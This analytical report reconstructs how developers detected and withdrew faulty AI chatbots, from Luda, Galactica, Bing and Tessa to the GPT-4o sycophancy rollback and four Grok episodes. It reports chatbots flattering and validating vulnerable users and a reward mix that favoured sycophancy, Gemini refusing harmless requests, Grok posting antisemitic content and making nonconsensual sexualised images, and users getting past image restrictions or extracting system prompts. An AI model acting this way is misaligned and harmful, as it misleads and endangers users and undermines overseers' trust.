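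Luda returned on 27 October 2022, 21 months after its suspension. Scatter Lab had tested the new version for about three weeks. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of its answers in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. At that rate, a user would still get an average of 1.3 unsafe answers in every 300. The new Luda kept only the name and persona of the original and used a different model to compose its sentences.

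### Galactica, November 2022

Galactica was a language model for science, trained on data that included 48 million papers. Meta and its project Papers with Code opened a public demo on 15 November 2022, and users soon found that it could produce convincing nonsense in the style of a scientific article. Vice reported that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, so the demo had a filter, but it did not stop the model from inventing facts.

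Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Press accounts such as *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) give three days, but the demo was open for only about two, so the way of counting changes the figure by half.

Papers with Code announced the pause without giving a reason and thanked the public for its feedback. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing" the demo. His annoyance suggests that criticism prompted the withdrawal, but it doesn't show who ordered it.

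Ross Taylor, a member of the Galactica team, gave a fuller explanation a year later in a comment that Willison (2023) republished. The team had only eight people, who were overworked and released the demo without checks. They had known what critics might say but "lost sight of the obvious". Better monitoring would have helped them little, because they knew about the weakness before anyone outside could complain but did not realize how much it mattered until the outcry.

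Meta's demo website stayed offline, but the model remained in circulation. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), LeCun called the project "paused" on 18 November, and Papers with Code continued to offer the models to researchers. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, noted on 29 November that anyone could still use the code.

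### Bing and Tessa: warnings months earlier

Microsoft kept its next controversial chatbot available. On 7 February 2023 it opened a preview of a new Bing with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within about a week, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. On 16 February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour exchange in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

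Microsoft had acknowledged the problem in a blog post the day before, explaining that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The limits suited the fault, which appeared mostly in long conversations, and Microsoft said most people found what they wanted within five questions. Four days later, the company raised the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 per day.

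By these dates, Microsoft acted ten days after the launch and two days after admitting the fault. But in late February 2023, commentators pointed to a November 2022 post on Microsoft's own support forum. In it, a user complained of rude and hostile answers from a Bing chatbot called Sydney, a name the 2023 chatbot also used for itself. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

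That explanation did not settle whether the complaint was about the same fault. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had first denied using OpenAI's models in the Indian tests, then conceded that small trials had included an early version of what became GPT-4. So the forum post may have described the later problem almost three months before the launch. The post does not prove that the responsible staff knew about the problem, since they may not have read it.

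Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to help prevent eating disorders. On 29 May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported on Instagram that Tessa had given her advice on losing weight and cutting calories, which can be dangerous for people with these disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline the next day and said it had learned of the problem the night before. However, NPR reported in June that another eating-disorder charity had sent NEDA screenshots of worrying diet advice from Tessa the previous autumn.

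NEDA's detection lag therefore depends on whether those screenshots count as detection. Staff may have seen them as one bad script they could correct, rather than a sign that the whole chatbot was unsafe. Responsibility was also divided between NEDA and Cass, the company that ran Tessa. Cass had added a generative AI feature in 2022, and NEDA said it had neither known of the change nor approved it. If so, NEDA had little reason to read an odd answer as a new fault.

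### Gemini's images of people, February to August 2024

Google could withdraw part of a service because the faulty part was easy to separate. On 1 February 2024 it added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Around 20 February, users on X began sharing historically inaccurate pictures made with Gemini, such as images of Black and Asian people in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google admitted the inaccuracies on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people the next day, while the rest of the chatbot kept working.

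Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the fault in a blog post on 23 February. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for footballers would not always produce people of the same ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

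Google paused the feature about a day after publicly admitting the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that it should return within a few weeks, but Google did not announce its return until 28 August, just over six months after the pause. The restored feature used a newer image model and was at first available only to paying users in English.

### What reporters could and could not date

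Gemini drew pictures of people for about 19 days before the complaints spread and for two days afterwards. Luda ran for about 17 days before 8 January and for three or four days after it. If Google had reacted to the outcry twice as fast, it would have shortened the 21 days of exposure by only one day. These splits are approximate because the press dates an outcry from when it becomes news, and individual users may have complained earlier.

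Reporters can date a removal well because many users see the service stop, but only the organisation can tell them when its staff first knew of the problem. Microsoft and NEDA each said when they learned of the problems with Tay and Tessa, but both had an interest in seeming prompt. Kim's blog post about Luda is better evidence because he wrote it before the suspension, when he was still defending the decision to keep Luda running.

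Most of the people who made the decisions are also unidentified. Lee signed Microsoft's apology and Raghavan signed Google's explanation, but neither named the person who ordered the withdrawal. These six scandals cannot show how companies handle faults that never reach the newspapers.

Some of the missing information emerged later. Taylor described the Galactica team's state of mind a year afterward, and Microsoft conceded the point about its Indian tests about 16 months after Bing's launch. Both disclosures suggested that there had been warning signs before the public outcry. Timelines that reporters assemble in the first week are therefore likely to date the developer's awareness too late, and so overstate its detection lag and understate its decision time.

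## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 in OpenAI's own account

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI published a day-by-day account of a fault in ChatGPT, including what its testers had noticed before users did. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

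Some of the answers that users posted were silly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Other answers were dangerous. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. Because some of these prompts were jokes or tests, the screenshots don't show how often the model wrote such things to people who were really ill.

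### From Thursday's rollout to Tuesday night

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff then monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could clearly see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began rolling ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

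The rollback started on the night of Monday 28 April, according to Peters in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, "hopefully today". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the rollback as finished. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the statement appeared late that Tuesday.

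OpenAI gave days but few hours, so most of the intervals are ranges. The table takes "night" to mean between 6 p.m. and midnight.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Thursday 24 April | Sunday 27 April | 2 to 4 days |
| Awareness to first mitigation | Sunday 27 April | Late Sunday night | Less than a day |
| Decision and execution time together | Sunday 27 April | Tuesday night | 42 to 72 hours |
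| The rollback alone | Monday night | Tuesday night | Around 24 hours (OpenAI's figure) |
| Exposure time | Thursday 24 April | Tuesday night | 4¾ to 6 days |

The time OpenAI took to decide on the rollback is hard to separate from the time it took to carry it out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had decided to revert by Sunday. If so, staff decided within hours and took 42 to 72 hours to carry out the decision, including the day that passed before the rollback began. If managers gave the order only on Monday night, the decision took 18 to 48 hours and carrying it out took 24 hours.

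Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says the whole episode lasted about 3.5 days. That is about how long a free user would have had the update if they got it around midday on Friday and lost it on Monday night. A paying user who was among the first to get the update and the last to lose it would have had it for at least a day longer.

OpenAI wrote that the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It probably moved users back in steps, since it finished with free users before paying ones, but it didn't explain that order.

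OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted when the update came out that customers could also use the newest ChatGPT model through the API, under the name *chatgpt-4o-latest*, which is reassigned as newer models are released. If that name was reassigned to the April update, those customers got the faulty weights without Sunday night's correction to the app's system prompt.

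### The new system prompt

The old system prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison (2025) could compare the two in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* only because a well-known jailbreaker had extracted both from ChatGPT.

Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, at first blamed the system prompt that the update had launched with. He wrote on X that it had unintended effects and that staff had found an "antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" wording was not the cause, and other observers told Willison that this wording had been in the prompt for much longer. If managers had relied on McLaughlin's diagnosis, they might have stopped after changing the prompt.

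OpenAI said the change reduced much of the harm but gave no measurements. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a prompt can't simply switch off sycophancy once training has put it in a model's weights. After the first fix, a journalist asked ChatGPT whether they were one of the smartest, most interesting and most impressive people alive. It called them "one of the most interesting people I know", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). The reply was an improvement, but it was still flattering.

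### How several good changes made a bad model

OpenAI trains its GPT-4o updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. Different signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI designed to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

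As an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 8 − 3*w* and the flattering answer's is 6 + 3*w*. The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to *w*, starting from 0, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 7.4 to 6.6, so engineers who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Together they raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

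Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. Lambert thinks this reward was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning raises whichever reward is easiest to raise.

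It is less certain how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who met in an improvised war room on the Monday identified one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. By Friday OpenAI was more cautious, calling its findings an early assessment and saying that each change may have contributed. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. Retraining the model without each change in turn would have shown how much each one mattered, but OpenAI's account does not describe such an experiment.

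### Why the checks passed

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the update did well on them. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

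OpenAI next compared several candidate versions in an A/B test with a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the test measured much the same thing as the new reward, which had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up. It counted thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so a flattering model was bound to do well. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that the approval was the problem.

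The remaining check was a trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers felt that the model was slightly off. Managers had to choose between a few people's impressions and good quantitative results. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

### Whether OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a reason to stop the launch. In either case,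 the people best placed to recognise the fault had noticed something before the public complained.

Managers had heard the testers' doubts but had not accepted that there was a fault, so the detection lag is still greater than zero. But part of that lag resulted from the company's decision to give more weight to other evidence than to the testers' warning.

Altman's posts suggest that OpenAI was aware of the problem before Sunday. According to The Star, he agreed on Friday 25 April with a user who said the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and promised to fix it. By Saturday The Decoder had quoted him as saying that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. If his Friday reply counts as awareness, the detection lag was less than 48 hours. However, "lately" suggests that the user was also complaining about earlier versions, so Altman may have been acknowledging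 a familiar weakness without realising that the new update had made it much worse.

People had complained about ChatGPT's flattery for weeks. On 22 April, two days before the rollout, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) linked the complaints to a 27 March update and noted that members of OpenAI's model behaviour team had talked in February of getting rid of "empty praise". On 18 April, a user called ChatGPT the biggest suckup they had ever met, in a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. In a 27 April post quoted by Fortune, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates".

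### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a model that was itself sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored the version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back to an older one would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 instead. The March version is more likely, because OpenAI said it had returned to the "previous" version, and its *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-4o in January and March 2025, after the November one.

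The exposure time therefore depends on how one defines the fault. The extreme flattery of the April update lasted for five or six days. A milder form began in March and continued after the rollback, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default model until August, when it released GPT-5. On that definition the exposure lasted more than four months. (OpenAI (2026) later brought GPT-4o back for some paying users, before retiring it from ChatGPT that February.)

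Any judgment of the harm should consider the longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They do not tie these cases to the few days of the April update, and a faster rollback to the March version might have prevented only a few of them.

### A quick correction or an avoidable launch

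The article in The Star, which first appeared in *Inc.*, praises OpenAI's speed. Altman identified a complaint on a Friday, and by Sunday staff had shipped a first fix. Lambert also thinks OpenAI handled the response very well, and he attributes the fault to an ordinary error in training and testing. The correction was quicker than Google's withdrawal of Gemini's feature for generating images of people, which came three weeks after the feature launched.

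Georgetown Law focuses more on the launch, which went ahead despite the testers' doubts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the update went from a small test group to everyone within two days. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users over the weekend, at most about 25 million weekly users would have had the faulty version, assuming it chose them at random.

The dates support the critics more than the admirers. If OpenAI had begun the same 24-hour rollback on Friday night, when Altman had already promised a fix, it would have finished three days earlier and cut the exposure by at least half. The public would never have been exposed to this update if managers had listened to the testers. A faster rollback could have saved only part of the final 24 hours.

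### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised six changes:

- to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block launches over problems with honesty, reliability or personality even when the numbers look good
- to let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch
- to give expert testers' impressions more weight
- to improve its automated tests and A/B tests
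- to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* cites OpenAI figures showing that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests, and that early measurements of real use showed a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but the company chose the tests itself. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that occasional blog posts with "self-selected metrics" don't let the public judge whether harm is declining over time.

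The promise to block launches has stronger support. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the model in September 2026. It had improved in some respects but "regressed" in deception and in seeking authorisation. OpenAI had listed deception among the behaviours that would block a launch. The case doesn't settle whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular update because a few testers disliked its tone, since an agent that acts without permission is a more obvious danger than a chatbot with an irritating manner.

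OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. Its April 2025 release notes described the faulty update as making "subtle changes" to how the model responds. That June, the notes on an upgrade to ChatGPT's Advanced Voice feature listed known limitations, such as occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds. But the notes on updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 describe improvements in style and list no known limitations in the models' behaviour. The notes, which run to August 2026, also don't mention an opt-in alpha phase. OpenAI may have published limitations elsewhere or run an alpha phase that the notes don't mention.

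The release notes also record a later rollback, of an update to a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI began rolling it back on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI did not say how soon the monitoring caught the rise, so the two responses can't be compared in detail. The case does show that software can detect a change in behaviour when the change affects something it can count, such as content flags.

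A later, stranger fault did not trigger a comparable alarm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, Gizmodo reported, but OpenAI did not consider this very concerning at the time. Staff investigated again after GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 and found the habit especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Selectable personalities were one of the remedies OpenAI had proposed after the sycophancy episode.

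## Grok's emergency fixes, 2025 and 2026

Between February 2025 and January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made emergency corrections to its chatbot Grok for four different faults. Outsiders could see each fault soon after it appeared, because anyone on X, the social network xAI owns, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. Times in the table are Pacific.

| Episode | Onset | Awareness at xAI | Correction | Exposure time |
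|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction shielding Musk and Trump | Unknown | By 23 February 2025 | Old prompt restored | Unknown |
| "White genocide" replies | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. | Unknown | Old prompt restored | Between a few hours and a day |
| Antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July | Replies disabled on 8 July at 3:13 p.m. | About 16 hours |
| Sexualised edits of photographs | 24 December 2025 or earlier | By 2 January 2026 | Partial limits on 8 and 14 January | 21 days or more on X, longer elsewhere |

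### Two unauthorised prompt changes

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. They found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin said staff "immediately" restored the old wording once users pointed out the change, but he did not say when the employee had made it, so it is unknown how long the change went undetected.

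Users detected the fault for the company, and nothing had stopped one employee from changing the prompt for everybody. Babuschkin still thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", since users could read the prompt.

For the May episode, xAI gave a precise onset. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* quotes its statement that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May. California was on daylight time by then, so if xAI really meant standard time, the change came an hour later. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has called imagined, in replies about other subjects. One user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that did not mention baseball, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post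 false, offensive things on X?*

Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the replies stopped after a few hours, and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* describes the bot as apparently normal the next day. The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt, which makes this a rollback. CNBC Africa noted that the company did not comment publicly until late on Thursday 15 May, so its statement can't establish when staff found out.

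In mid-May, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same prompt change. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, users asked about the Holocaust later. If they asked after the rollback, either the restored prompt had not yet reached every copy of the bot or something else caused the replies.

xAI admitted that the person responsible had got round its existing review of prompt changes. IT-Online lists the three remedies it announced. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and deal with faults that its automatic systems missed.

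### Sixteen hours in July

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved the bot "significantly". Over that weekend, Czopek reports, the company added instructions to the published prompt for Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On Tuesday 8 July, the bot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted a series of antisemitic remarks.

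xAI explained the episode late on Friday night, in a thread that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company had changed some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that does its work before the model answers. The change accidentally added a block of old instructions to the prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and looked for the cause by ablation, which means taking out parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes.

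xAI blamed three instructions it had given Grok: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. The company said these led Grok to go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours and 13 minutes after the change, according to the full thread reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to detect the problem. Staff then left the bot running for another 3 to 9 hours. Disabling a bot's replies is technically quick, so they probably spent most of that time deciding whether to do it. xAI said it acted because of "increased abusive usage", which suggests that staff had first hoped to find the cause without a shutdown.

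The withdrawal was partial. Grok could still answer X users with images (PinkNews, *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts*, 2025) and chat with people privately (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). At about 4 p.m. Pacific, Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

xAI then deleted the old instructions and replayed the threads that had set the bot off. It turned public replies back on as it published its explanation, more than three days after the shutdown.

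### Doubts about xAI's explanation

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist antisemitic posts*. KnowTechie reports that he said this because he had found examples in which Grok started the hateful content without provocation. These examples are stronger evidence against Musk's 9 July claim that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" than against xAI's thread, because an instruction not to fear giving offence could produce offensive posts without a hostile user.

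The weekend's changes to the published prompt give a better reason for doubt. The new line about politically incorrect claims is not among the three that xAI blamed, but The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found from the GitHub logs that the company removed it on Tuesday night. A similar line soon returned. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes updated prompts that still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". The two sets of prompts may belong to different Grok products, but xAI evidently suspected the line on Tuesday and by Saturday did not think it had to be removed permanently. The Decoder called the company's account "a flimsy excuse" and attributed the problem to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model.

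The timing partly supports xAI's explanation. Grok had been running with the new line since the weekend, and the worst posts came within a day of the code change. But the new line and the code change could both have contributed, just as several changes together made GPT-4o sycophantic. xAI could have tested this by replaying the same threads without the new line and then without the old lines, but it reported results only for removing the old lines.

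### Further changes to Grok 4

Musk had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, while the bot's text replies were still off. On 15 July xAI announced that it had mitigated two faults in the model, which Willison (2025) describes. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. Reporters had described the second fault before xAI apologised, but xAI did not mention it in the apology.

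Both repairs were lines in the system prompt. One told the model to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and staff soon added "even when asked". If the faults were present at launch, users were exposed to them for about six days.

xAI had written the first of these lines earlier for another product. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study of how people view system prompts, shows the 2026 paper's readers several changes to the prompt of the bot on X within one week, and the sentence about independent analysis is in the version of 12 July. Grok 4's own prompt got it about three days later. A company with several prompts has to repeat each correction in all of them, and can miss one.

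### Whether the safeguards promised in May were working

xAI had kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts by July, and reporters used the files to date the weekend's changes. Publication probably could not have exposed the revived instructions, however, because they came from old code that added them to the prompt.

It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the 7 July change. xAI wrote in its thread that the bot goes through standard tests before a release, including simulated attacks, but didn't say whether this update passed them. A rule that requires review of prompt edits might not cover a change to the software around the prompt.

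The evidence for round-the-clock monitoring is weaker still. Heise online wrote in May that the team was in place, but CNBC Africa and The Decoder described it as a plan. The July thread says only that "technical staff" monitor Grok and that user feedback helps significantly. The fault began at 11 p.m. and staff noticed it the next morning. Perhaps nobody was watching overnight, or staff saw too few bad replies to recognise a pattern.

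Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. That is too few to staff one post around the clock, which takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. The team's task was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so other staff may have monitored Grok's replies. But after the July episode, xAI said it had added more monitoring and more checks before release, which suggests the measures it promised in May had not been enough.

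### Sexualised edits of real people's photographs

On 24 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could edit images with Grok. They could alter other people's photographs without asking, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. According to the timeline in Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026), requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. The timeline also cites an analysis that found users making similar images from 20 December, so the practice may have started before the announcement.

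Grok's posts are poor evidence of when xAI learned of the problem. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out on 2 January that a widely shared "apology" for an image of two young girls was text the chatbot had generated at a user's request. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had also posted that "we" had identified lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing them, but it is unclear whether staff wrote that post.

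Musk responded to the issue with a laughing emoji on 2 January and posted a warning against making illegal content on 3 January. He had the authority to close the feature, and he therefore knew of the problem at least six days before the first restriction.

The warnings began much earlier. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams had repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. A person who worked on Grok's image generator estimated that the bot had complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone since the spring of 2025. In June, a post on X about such edits drew more than 27 million views. If these earlier cases count as the same fault, it began months before December, and the new feature mainly spread it to more users.

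### The January restrictions and tests of them

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that on 8 January 2026 X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. Fortune (2026) dates Grok's announcement to 9 January, possibly because of time zones. The limit was meant to help the company identify users who misused the tool, but Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that people could give false details and use temporary payment methods.

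The limit also applied only to edits that free users requested in public replies. These users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the X app, according to TechSpot (2026). Grok's separate app did not change.

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for paying or free users. DW reported that X would also stop all users from generating such images with Grok on X in places where they are illegal. Grok's standalone app and website were still producing nude images of real people the next day, according to the press reports in Dupré's timeline.

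Several groups tested the new limits:

| Test | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters reporters, first round | 14–16 January | Sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts |
| AI Forensics, 2,000 user conversations | 19 January | An "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity |
| Euronews, one prompt | 20 January | Refusal |
| Reuters reporters, second round | 27–28 January | Sexualised images from 29 of 43 prompts |

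The nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that they often told Grok the person was vulnerable or had not agreed. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical or near-identical prompts.

Grok's rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds. With so few prompts, a difference this large would occur about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

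AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that users could avoid the restrictions by making the same edits privately on Grok's own website or in its image generator, Grok Imagine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). The restrictions did more to reduce public images on X. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok's account there was largely ignoring requests for bikinis, although it would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

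In June 2026, a *Wired* investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of famous women. xAI removed the links the reporters had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Removing those links did not show whether users could still make new images.

### How many images Grok made

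Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues had two AI models examine 525,000 of them and reviewed some of the results by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images over 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the full 4.6 million. Its total is higher partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children as well as women. Its definition of a sexualised image also included people in swimwear.

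The sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling that proportion up to 4.6 million images gives the widely quoted figure of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but that figure is the middle of the range, so the true number could be lower.

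An earlier count supports the lower of the two totals. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Together, these figures suggest that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found.

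AI Forensics published its figures on 5 January, so xAI could have read an outside measurement of the problem three days before its first restriction. The lower estimate averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, Grok's account made about a million between Musk's warning on 3 January and the first restriction on 8 January.

### Why each fix left room for the next fault

In February and May 2025, xAI restored an earlier version of a prompt. In July it shut off most public replies, then removed old code and rewrote the prompt. In January 2026 it restricted who could use an image feature and later which images the feature would produce. xAI did not describe retraining the model in any of these fixes, although The Decoder reported that it intended to use retraining to stop Grok 4 from consulting Musk's posts.

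The first two faults both happened because an employee changed the prompt without approval. This was still possible after February, and it happened again in May. The new review rules in May addressed that cause, but the July fault entered the prompt through code. Each repair targeted the way the previous fault had entered the prompt and left other ways open.

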